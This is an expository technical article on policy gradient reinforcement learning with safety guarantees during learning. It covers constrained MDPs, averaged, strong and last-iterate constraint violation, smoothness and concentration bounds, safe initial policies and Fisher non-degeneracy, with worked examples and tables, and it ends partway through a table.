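# Policy gradient methods with formal safety guarantees during learning

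## Policy gradients, cost limits and what "safe during learning" can mean

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trying actions and observing what follows. The agent chooses its actions by a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A policy gradient method repeatedly makes small changes to these parameters in the direction that seems to raise the agent's reward. Engineers use such methods to train robot controllers and fine-tune language models.

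Ordinary policy gradient methods don't guarantee how the agent behaves during learning. Each update produces a new policy, which the agent must run to gather data for the next update, and the new policy may be worse or more dangerous than the old one. In a simulator a bad policy only wastes computing time, but on a real machine it can destroy the machine. Researchers have therefore modified these methods so that some limit on performance or harm provably holds during learning. The guarantees differ a good deal, and some methods with a proof of "zero violation" still allow the agent to run dangerous policies while it learns.

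### Policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chances of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a car that has to keep to its lane, the state might be its position and speed, the action a steering angle, and the reward the distance it covers. The agent doesn't know $r$ or $P$ beforehand and learns about them only by acting.

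A parametric policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with parameters $\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The lane-keeping car could draw its steering angle from a normal distribution whose mean is $\theta$ times the distance from the centre of the lane, so $\theta$ sets how sharply the car corrects itself. For a deep neural network, $\theta$ is all the network's weights. Randomness in the policy lets the agent try different actions and find better ones.

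Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$. The return of the policy is the reward it collects on average over all the trajectories it might produce, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

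### Estimating the gradient from trajectories

The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of the return, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. A policy gradient method estimates it and takes a step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\hat g_k,$$

where $\hat g_k$ is the estimate and $\alpha$ the step size. The policies $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$ that come out of this are the iterates.

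At first sight the agent cannot compute $\nabla J$ at all, since the return depends on transition probabilities that it does not know. The way round this is to look at the logarithm of a trajectory's probability. The probability itself is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on $\theta$. The transition probabilities drop out of the derivative, and what remains is

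$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

The agent can evaluate everything inside the brackets from a trajectory it has just run. REINFORCE, the oldest estimator of this kind, averages over a batch of $N$ trajectories, each cut off after $H$ steps:

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s^i_t,a^i_t)-b\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)\Big).$$

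Each trajectory shifts the parameters towards making its own actions more likely, in proportion to how far its return exceeds the constant $b$. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the estimator's average and can greatly reduce its variance.

In a toy example with one state and one time step, the policy chooses between action A, which has a reward of 1, and action B, which has a reward of 0. It picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ this probability is 0.5, and the true gradient of the return is 0.25. With a baseline of $b=0$, the gradient estimate is 0.5 if the policy picks A and 0 if it picks B. These average to 0.25, though neither estimate equals it. With $b=0.5$, the estimate is exactly 0.25 for either action.

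REINFORCE is wasteful in longer problems because it multiplies every action by every reward, including rewards that came before the action and that the action cannot have influenced. The GPOMDP estimator drops those pairs:

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\sum_{t'=0}^{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^i_{t'}\mid s^i_{t'}).$$

This has the same average and usually less noise. It works just as well for signals other than reward. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses it to estimate the gradients of both the return and the safety constraints from one batch of trajectories.

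### Why performance goes down as well as up

Noise is one reason an update can make the policy worse. Suppose action A in the toy case gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal chance, which is still 1 on average, and the agent estimates its gradient from a single trajectory with $b=0$. One time in four, it picks A, receives −1 and gets an estimate of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. With a step size of 2, it then moves to $\theta=-1$, where it picks the better action only 27 percent of the time and its expected return falls from 0.5 to 0.27. A larger batch makes such errors rarer but requires more trajectories.

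Even exact gradients would not solve the problem, because a gradient describes the slope at only one point. If a car corrects its course too weakly, a somewhat larger $\theta$ helps, but a much larger $\theta$ makes it swerve from side to side. Neural networks are especially prone to this. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes them as liable to a collapse in performance after a bad update. The damage can also persist after the update, because the worsened policy gathers the next batch of data.

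Safety limits add another source of oscillation. Many methods for learning under a limit penalize harm, raising the penalty when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when harm is below the limit. The policy and the penalty can then keep oscillating as each responds to the other. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens with a standard method of this type even on a problem with only two actions.

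Safety during learning matters mainly when the agent learns, or finishes learning, on the real system rather than in a simulator. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some of the actions it tries could damage the arm or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby.

### Cost returns, limits and margins

One way to express such harms is to subtract them from the reward. The designer then has to decide how much assembled product is worth one collision, and the agent will accept collisions whenever the exchange is favourable. The alternative is to keep harm in a separate account and put a ceiling on it. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does this by adding one or more cost functions $C(s,a)$ to the model, each with a limit $d$. The cost return is the same kind of discounted expectation as the return,

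$$J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the learning problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d .$$

A policy that meets every limit is feasible. The margin $d-J_C(\theta)$ measures how far a policy's cost is below its limit. It is positive below the limit, zero at it and negative above it. About half the literature uses a utility $u$ that must stay above a threshold $b$ instead of a cost that must stay below a limit. Setting $C=-u$ and $d=-b$ converts the utility form to the cost form and leaves the margin unchanged.

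The cost return is an average over trajectories, so a feasible policy can still exceed the cost limit on some of them. If nine trajectories in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 40, the cost return is 4. This satisfies a limit of 10, even though one trajectory in ten has four times that cost. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) adopts a stricter formulation, which forbids the agent to enter an unsafe state at any time step.

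The agent also does not know $J_C$. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the agent can only estimate it from what it has observed so far, and the most direct way to observe a policy's cost is to run that policy. An agent that must never break the limit therefore needs a feasible policy to start from. Proofs that tolerate some violations usually need only Slater's condition, which assumes that some policy satisfies the limit with a positive margin, even if no one knows which.

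### What a method can promise

Let a run of learning produce the policies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$. Some guarantees concern only the return. Monotonic improvement means that no update lowers it:

$$J(\theta_{k+1})\ge J(\theta_k)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

A weaker requirement is that the agent never does worse than some trusted policy $\pi_b$, perhaps the controller already in service:

$$J(\theta_k)\ge J(\pi_b)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

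Both work as safety guarantees if the reward already reflects all the harm that matters, but otherwise neither limits harm. Conservative exploration is a looser version of the baseline requirement that compares running totals instead of single policies. Efroni and colleagues describe how conservative exploration algorithms play the baseline policy for a while to build up a budget, then use it for risky experiments. They add that the algorithms are too cautious to do well in practice.

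For limits on cost, the most demanding of the common guarantees is safe exploration, which Ni and Kamgarpour define as the feasibility of every iterate:

$$J_C(\theta_k)\le d\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Even a guarantee that covers every iterate can miss unsafe policies, because some algorithms also run policies that are not iterates. A zeroth-order method estimates the gradient by running slightly perturbed copies of the current policy and comparing the results, and an iterate just inside the limit may have perturbed copies outside it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that the margin of every iterate stays above a fixed positive amount and the margin of every perturbed copy stays above half that amount. The guarantee of Achiam and colleagues is somewhat looser than safe exploration, because it lets each new policy exceed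 the limit by up to an amount that depends on how far one update may move the policy.

Other guarantees add up what happened over the whole run. Write $[x]_+$ for $x$ when $x$ is positive and for zero otherwise. The averaged violation is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$\Big[\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(J_C(\theta_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\le\varepsilon ,$$

and this is the form in which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, state their result. They prove that the averaged violation shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, up to a constant and, for restricted classes of policies, an approximation error.

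Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the violation from $\varepsilon$ to zero by running the algorithm with a tighter limit, $d-\kappa$ in place of $d$, where $\kappa$ is large enough to absorb the remaining error. The title is easy to misread, because the proof brings only the averaged violation to zero. Ni and Kamgarpour list the result under averaged violation in their comparison of methods.

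The weakness of any averaged guarantee lies in where the brackets stand. The sum runs over signed terms, so a policy far inside the limit cancels one far outside it. Strong violation takes the positive part of each term first:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[J_C(\theta_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

A bound on this sum implies a bound on the averaged violation, but the reverse does not hold. Efroni and colleagues pointed out these "error cancellations" in 2020. They could bound the strong violation for algorithms that solve a linear program at every step. For the less computationally demanding algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether this could be improved. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not consider it safe to make up for a violation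 in one episode with extra caution in another. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved the first bound on the strong violation for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and multiplier together. They give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives overly safely in the next, which does not undo the crash.

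The bound in that 2024 paper is barely sublinear, meaning that the total excess grows only slightly more slowly than the number of episodes $T$; it may grow as $T^{0.93}$. The bound on the average excess per episode then falls as $T^{-0.07}$, so cutting it to a tenth would take more than $10^{14}$ times as many episodes. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, prove a much stronger bound, under which the total stays constant apart from logarithmic factors however long the run. However, the constant covers an opening phase in which the proof allows every policy to break the limit by the largest amount possible. In their experiments, on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, the total levels off early while that of the competing methods keeps growing. But they used a safety buffer 100,000 times smaller than the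 theory prescribes, because the full buffer would have made learning too cautious, so the experiments support the algorithm's design more than the theorem.

The last kind of guarantee ignores the run and looks only at its end:

$$J_C(\theta_T)\le d ,$$

or, in a weaker form, an excess that tends to zero as $T$ grows. One might expect an averaged guarantee to deliver at least this much, but it does not. What it certifies is a mixture policy, which picks one of the $T$ iterates at random and runs that. Lu and colleagues object that this means storing every policy from the whole run, and that the limit then holds only in expectation over the draw, while the policy actually drawn may break it badly. A guarantee for the last iterate needs a method that settles down. According to *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), its proof was the first to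 show, at a definite rate, that the policies themselves converge when an algorithm updates policy and price in step.

### In expectation, with high probability, with exact gradients

Any of these formulas can hold in several senses, because randomness enters in more than one place. $J_C$ already accounts for the randomness of the trajectories. The learning run is also random because the agent estimates its gradients from sampled trajectories, so a second run from the same starting point produces different policies. A mixture policy adds another random draw at the end.

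Some proofs remove the randomness of the run by assuming exact gradients, meaning that the agent can compute $J$, $J_C$ and their gradients without error. Such a proof shows that the update rule is sound, but the result does not apply to an agent that has to learn from samples. Achiam and colleagues' guarantee for every iterate relies on this assumption, as Ni and Kamgarpour note. So does the proof of last-iterate convergence in Müller and colleagues' 2024 paper, although their bound on strong violation does cover an agent that starts without knowing the environment.

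A guarantee in expectation averages over possible runs. For a single iterate it would be $\mathbb{E}[J_C(\theta_k)]\le d$. Suppose the first batch determines, with equal probability, whether every policy in a run has cost 4 or every policy has cost 16. The expected cost is 10 at every step, so the algorithm satisfies the guarantee under a limit of 10, even though half of its runs exceed that limit throughout. Ding and colleagues' result for restricted policy classes takes the positive part of the violation within each run before averaging over runs, so safe runs cannot offset unsafe ones. Within a run, however, iterates below the limit can still offset those above it.

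A high-probability guarantee fixes a failure probability $\delta$ in advance:

$$\Pr\big(J_C(\theta_k)\le d\ \text{ for every } k\le T\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The guarantee depends on whether "for every $k$" is inside or outside the probability. If each single update fails with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of at least one failure over $T$ updates can be as large as $T\delta$, which is why the 2026 theorem on perturbed policies holds with probability $1-T\delta$. To keep the overall risk to 5 percent over a thousand updates, the agent must hold the risk of each update to 0.005 percent. The extra data this requires grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. The guarantee puts no bound on what happens in the remaining 5 percent of runs.

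### One run under every guarantee

In this example, the cost limit is 10 and a run consists of 100 policies whose cost returns alternate between 4 and 16, starting with 4, so the margins alternate between 6 and −6. The riskier policies have a reward return of 8, while the safer ones and the trusted baseline policy have a reward return of 5.

| Guarantee | What happens in the run | Does it hold? |
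|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | The return falls at 49 of the 99 updates | No |
| Never below the baseline | The return is never lower than 5 | Yes |
| Every iterate feasible | 50 of the 100 policies break the limit | No |
| Averaged violation at most ε | The average cost return is exactly 10 | Yes, for any ε |
| Averaged violation zero | The average cost return is exactly 10 | Yes |
| Small strong violation | The excesses add up to 50 × 6 = 300, and grow in proportion to the length of the run | No |
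| Last iterate feasible | The hundredth policy costs 16 | No |

The example is a little artificial in how regular it is, but the problem it shows is real. Müller and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 paper with policies that alternate between safe and unsafe. They stress that the cancellation comes from the underlying method, not just from loose proofs. The method circles around the solution and converges only on average.

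Small changes to the run show how much each verdict depends on details. If the run stops after 99 policies, the last policy has a cost of 4 and is feasible, but only by luck, because the policies have not converged. If the algorithm internally tightens the limit to 9, as Bai and colleagues' method would, the costs might alternate between 3 and 15. The average is then safely below 10, but half the policies still break the limit. If the mixture of all 100 policies is deployed, its expected cost is exactly 10, but there is a one-half probability that the policy controlling the machine has a cost of 16.

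The baseline guarantee holds here only because the reward leaves out the harm. If the reward were minus the cost and the baseline had a cost return of 10, requiring every iterate to match the baseline would mean requiring every iterate to be feasible, and the run fails that requirement. The run would still satisfy the running-total version of conservative exploration, because each policy with cost 4 offsets the excess cost of the next one.

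An averaged guarantee also doesn't show how bad the worst policy is. Ninety-nine policies with a cost of zero and one with a cost of 1,000 also average 10. Strong violation includes that policy's excess of 990, but it too combines frequency with severity, so a total of 300 can mean fifty moderate breaches or one enormous one. Zuo and colleagues motivate their work with power grids, where stress on the equipment accumulates, and with automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. A small total excess is a good guarantee for the power grid. It is less suitable for anaesthesia, because a constant bound on the total can still allow one severe breach. The guarantee suited to anaesthesia is that every policy the agent runs is feasible.

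## What a safety proof has to assume and estimate

An agent that must keep every policy feasible has to know something about the next policy's cost before running it, and all it has is data from the current policy. Many proofs bridge this gap with some version of one inequality. For a proposed change $\Delta$ in the parameters,

$$J_C(\theta+\Delta)\;\le\;\underbrace{\hat J_C(\theta)+e_0}_{\text{cost now}}\;+\;\underbrace{\langle \hat g_C,\Delta\rangle+e_1\|\Delta\|}_{\text{slope}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2}_{\text{curvature}} .$$

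Here $\hat J_C$ and $\hat g_C$ are estimates of the cost return and its gradient, $e_0$ and $e_1$ are bounds on their errors, and $L$ is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change. If the right-hand side is at most $d$, the step is safe. The same inequality with the signs reversed gives a lower bound on the reward return, which a proof of monotonic improvement requires.

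### How far a return can move

Using a random policy can help the agent know $L$, even though the return depends on an environment it hasn't explored, because randomness smooths the return as a function of the policy's parameters. Take a one-step task in which the action is any real number and the reward is 1 for a positive action and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy that always plays $a=\theta$ has a return that jumps from 0 to 1 at $\theta=0$, so no finite $L$ exists. If the policy instead draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the return becomes a smooth S-shaped curve whose second derivative never exceeds $0.242/\sigma^2$ in absolute value.

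Smoothing policies are the general version of this. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which appeared in the REINFORCE estimator, is called the score. A policy class is smoothing if there are constants $\xi_1,\xi_2,\xi_3$ such that, in every state and for every $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_a\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|\le\xi_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_a\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2\le\xi_2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_a\|\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta\|\le\xi_3 ,$$

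where the averages run over the policy's own actions. These conditions concern only the policy, which the designer writes. Together with a bound $R$ on the size of the reward, they fix a valid $L$ for every possible set of transition probabilities.

The derivation uses the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$ in size. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives

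$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits counting for less. It follows that $\|\nabla J\|\le \xi_1R/(1-\gamma)^2$. Differentiating the return twice gives

$$\nabla^2 J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^{\top}+\nabla^2\log\pi)\,Q+\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla Q^{\top}+\nabla Q\,\nabla\log\pi^{\top}\big].$$

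The terms that multiply $Q$ contribute at most $(\xi_2+\xi_3)R/(1-\gamma)$. In the two cross terms, $\nabla Q$ comes only from rewards after the present step, so its size is at most $\gamma\xi_1R/(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding everything up,

$$L=\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\frac{2\gamma\xi_1^2}{1-\gamma}+\xi_2+\xi_3\Big),$$

and a bound on the second derivative is also a bound on the error of a straight-line prediction:

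$$\big|J(\theta+\Delta)-J(\theta)-\langle\nabla J(\theta),\Delta\rangle\big|\le\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The curvature term in the opening inequality comes from this quadratic bound. For a cost return, $R$ bounds the size of the cost.

The cross terms make this $L$ larger than it has to be. A better proof differentiates the expected reward at each time step separately. The reward at step $t$ depends on $t+1$ actions, so its second derivative contains the square of a sum of $t+1$ scores. The score has mean zero in every state, whatever happened earlier, so products of scores from different steps average out. The squared length of the sum is then at most $(t+1)\xi_2$ on average, where a worst-case argument would give something of order $(t+1)^2$. Since $\sum_t\gamma^t(t+1)=1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the result is

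$$L^\star=\frac{R(\xi_2+\xi_3)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a Gaussian policy with mean $\theta^\top\phi(s)$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, where the features $\phi(s)$ have length at most $M$, the constants are $\xi_1=2M/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ and $\xi_2=\xi_3=M^2/\sigma^2$. (The lane-keeping car is of this type, with its distance from the centre as the only feature.) Softmax policies, which choose among finitely many actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(s,a)/\tau}$, have $\xi_1=2M/\tau$, $\xi_2=4M^2/\tau^2$ and $\xi_3=2M^2/\tau^2$. With $R=M=\sigma=\tau=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$:

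| Policy | $\xi_1$ | $\xi_2$ | $\xi_3$ | $L$ | $L^\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1,346 | 200 |
| Softmax | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7,800 | 600 |

The gap widens as the horizon gets longer. At $\gamma=0.99$ the Gaussian constant falls from about 1.28 million to 20,000.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the cost rises at a rate of 10 per unit of movement in the direction the agent wants to go. If the agent knew both numbers exactly, a step of length $x$ would be safe whenever $10x+\tfrac{L}{2}x^2\le 2$. The longest safe step is 0.048 with $L=1{,}346$ and 0.1 with $L^\star=200$.

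Even the improved constant is a worst case over all environments. In the one-step task above, the formula gives 2 at $\sigma=1$, about eight times the true value. The constant grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the policy's randomness $\sigma$ quadruples the constant and requires much smaller steps.

### How wrong an estimate can be

The agent can't run a trajectory forever, and stopping after $H$ steps leaves out the later rewards and costs. Ni and Kamgarpour bound the resulting bias for signals between −1 and 1, under the assumption that the score never exceeds some constant $G$ in length:

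$$\text{value: }\ \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},\qquad\qquad \text{gradient: }\ \frac{G\,\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+H}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $G=1$, truncating at 50 steps gives biases of at most 0.05 and 0.40. At 100 steps they are below 0.0003 and 0.003. Truncation bias is therefore easy to reduce, since every 22 extra steps shrink $\gamma^H$ by a factor of ten.

Random episode lengths can also remove this bias entirely. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) ends the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and adds up the rewards without discounting. A reward $t$ steps away counts only if the episode lasts that long, which happens with probability $\gamma^t$, so the average total is exactly the discounted return. At $\gamma=0.9$, an episode lasts ten steps on average. This makes a safety proof harder because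 episodes can be arbitrarily long, so their total reward lacks the fixed upper bound that the simplest tail bounds need.

Sampling noise is the larger problem. For $N$ truncated trajectories, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that each of the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\big|\hat J_C-\mathbb{E}\hat J_C\big|\le\frac{\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N}\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}},\qquad \big\|\hat g_C-\mathbb{E}\hat g_C\big\|\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,G}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}\sqrt N}\sqrt{\tfrac14+\ln\tfrac1\delta}.$$

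Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound for values and requires only that each trajectory's total lie in a fixed range. A vector version of Bernstein's inequality gives the bound for gradients. It also requires a bounded score and a batch of at least $8(\tfrac14+\ln\tfrac1\delta)$ trajectories, a minimum that is rarely restrictive. Adding the biases to these bounds gives $e_0$ and $e_1$ in the opening inequality.

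Suppose the earlier agent's margin of 2 and slope of 10 are now estimates, with $G=1$ and $L=200$, and each bound is allowed to fail with probability 0.025. With 10,000 trajectories, $e_0$ is about 0.30, $e_1$ is about 1.8, and the longest step the agent can certify is 0.084. With 1,000 trajectories, the longest step is 0.051. With 200 trajectories, $e_0$ alone is larger than the margin of 2, so the agent can't certify any step.

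Showing that a policy is feasible takes more trajectories the closer the policy is to the limit, because the required batch size grows with the inverse square of the estimated margin. At the same failure probability, an estimated margin of 2 requires about 220 trajectories, while a margin of 0.1 requires about 88,000. An agent whose best policy lies right at the limit therefore needs larger and larger batches as it improves.

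Requiring a bounded score is a real restriction, because the Gaussian policy, the most common choice for continuous actions, doesn't have one. Its score is $\phi(s)\,(a-\theta^\top\phi(s))/\sigma^2$, which grows without limit as the action moves away from the mean. The score's average size is finite, so the policy is still smoothing and $L$ is unaffected. But one extreme action can make a single trajectory's gradient estimate arbitrarily large, so inequalities that assume a fixed range no longer apply. Exponential tail bounds exist for Gaussian policies, but one known bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters, which Ni and Kamgarpour's bound does not have.

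Policies with bounded scores include softmax, softmax with linear features of bounded length, Gaussian policies with clipped actions, and Cauchy policies. The Cauchy distribution looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails. An action far from its centre is weak evidence about where the centre is, so the score stays small. This is mathematically convenient, but the heavy tails may be undesirable on a robot. About 6 percent of a Cauchy policy's actions land more than ten scale widths from the centre, which a Gaussian policy's actions would almost never do.

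Reusing old data can also break the bounds. If the trajectories come from an earlier policy, the agent has to multiply each one by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old. Many analyses of methods that reuse data assume that the variance of this weight is bounded, but that assumption can easily fail. Paczolay and colleagues give a one-step example with two Gaussian policies that differ only in their standard deviation. By their formula, the variance of the weight is 0.11 when the new standard deviation is 1.2 times the old one, 2.6 when it is 1.4 times, and infinite when it is $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ times or more.

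### Sharing out the failure probability

Each of these error bounds can fail. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities over all limits and updates. This holds even if the failures are not independent, and here each policy depends on the data from all the earlier ones. With $m$ limits and $T$ updates, Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee therefore holds with probability at least $1-mT\delta$.

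Equal shares of the overall budget $\delta$ work only if the number of updates is fixed in advance. Otherwise later updates have to get less, and a convenient choice for update $k$ is

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\Big(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\Big).$$

Neighbouring terms in the sum over updates cancel, so the total allocated to the first $K$ updates is $\delta\,(1-\tfrac{1}{K+1})$, which approaches $\delta$ but never exceeds it. With $\delta=0.05$, the first update gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the thousandth 0.00000005.

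In the value bound, $\ln(2/\delta_k)$ rises only from 4.4 at the first update to 17.5 at the thousandth, so the same accuracy requires a batch four times as large. Under Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of an estimate, the batch must grow in proportion to $1/\delta_k$, so the thousandth would be about 500,000 times the size of the first. Safety proofs therefore require exponential tails. Paczolay and colleagues prove convergence rather than safety, so they can work with a bound on the variance.

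The budget also has to cover repeated checks of the same data. If an agent keeps adding trajectories until its estimate seems precise enough, each check adds another chance of error. The Safe Policy Gradient algorithm collects trajectories this way, so it splits each $\delta_k$ again over the checks by the same formula.

### A safe place to start

None of this helps with the first policy, which the agent must choose before it has any data. Consider a one-step problem with two actions and a cost limit of 5. In one world, action A costs 0 and action B costs 20, and in the other the costs are swapped. A policy that picks A with probability $q$ has a cost return of $20(1-q)$ in the first world and $20q$ in the second. These add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more, and every first policy breaks the limit in at least one world.

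Both worlds nevertheless contain a policy with a margin of 5, so both satisfy the ordinary Slater condition, which requires only that a policy with a positive margin exists. Safe exploration needs the stronger condition that Ni and Kamgarpour assume, which is that the agent knows a starting parameter $\theta_0$ whose margin is at least some $\nu_s>0$ for every limit.

The margin must be positive. A policy with zero margin is feasible, but the agent could never confirm this from a finite batch, and it would have no room for the error terms in the opening inequality.

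The starting policy also has to belong to the policy class. A safe existing controller may have a form that no setting of $\theta$ reproduces. The engineer then has to fit the policy to the controller, and the fitted policy must itself have the margin.

### What is needed only to reach the best policy

In Ni and Kamgarpour's log-barrier method, every iterate is feasible if the log-probability has bounded derivatives, the starting point is known to be safe, and the extended MFCQ holds. The extended MFCQ ensures that there is a way back from the boundary. Feasibility does not imply that the agent learns anything useful, because an agent that starts safe and never updates its parameters also stays safe.

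A stronger result is hard to prove because the return can be nearly flat far from its maximum. The two-action policy from the earlier toy example picks A (reward 1) over B (reward 0) with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=-5$ it almost always picks B, and its return is 0.99 below the best possible. Because the policy rarely tries A, the gradient is only 0.0066, and an algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop here.

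Fisher non-degeneracy rules this out. The Fisher information matrix averages products of scores over the states and actions that the policy visits,

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}\big],$$

and the assumption is that all its eigenvalues stay above some $\mu_F>0$ for every $\theta$. Every direction in parameter space then changes the policy's behaviour noticeably somewhere that the agent actually goes. In the toy case $F$ is a single number, 0.25 at $\theta=0$ but 0.0066 at $\theta=-5$. According to *Stochastic Second-Order Methods Improve Best-Known Sample Complexity of SGD for Gradient-Dominated Function* (2022), the assumption implicitly guarantees that the agent can explore.

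The other assumption, bounded transfer error, concerns what the policy class can express. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$. A policy gradient method can use an advantage only as far as some combination of scores reproduces it. The best combination is the one that fits the advantage most closely on the states and actions that the current policy visits. The transfer error is the mean squared error of that same combination on the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit, and it is assumed never to exceed a constant $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$.

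Together the two assumptions turn a small gradient into a good policy. In a problem without cost limits, with $J^*$ the best possible return,

$$J^*-J(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{G}{\mu_F}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\| .$$

The proof uses the fact that $J^*-J(\theta)$ equals the average advantage under the optimal policy, divided by $1-\gamma$. The advantage splits into a part that the scores can fit and a part they can't. The part they can't fit gives the first term. The fitted part is a combination of scores with coefficient vector $F^{-1}\nabla J$, whose length is at most $\|\nabla J\|/\mu_F$, which gives the second term.

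More data shrinks only the second term. The first remains as an error in all the convergence results of *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues, 2023). With $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this error is 1, while returns can't exceed 10.

Fatkhullin and colleagues treat Gaussian policies as the standard example of Fisher non-degeneracy, and say that Cauchy policies satisfy it if their feature map has full row rank. Even for a Gaussian policy, the condition also depends on which states the policy visits. For the lane-keeping car, $F=\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2]/\sigma^2$, which would be zero if the car never left the centre of the lane.

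Tabular softmax, which has a separate parameter for every state and action, always fails the condition because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore use a relaxed version that ignores the directions in which changing the parameters has no effect, and bounds only the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. They prove that every kind of softmax policy fails even this version as the policy approaches determinism. Confining the parameters to a bounded region avoids this failure but excludes deterministic policies, and a finite problem without cost limits always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

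| Policy class | Bounded score | Fisher non-degeneracy | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular softmax | Yes | Relaxed version, with bounded parameters | Zero |
| Softmax with linear features | Yes, if the features are bounded | Relaxed version, with bounded parameters | Falls as the class gets richer |
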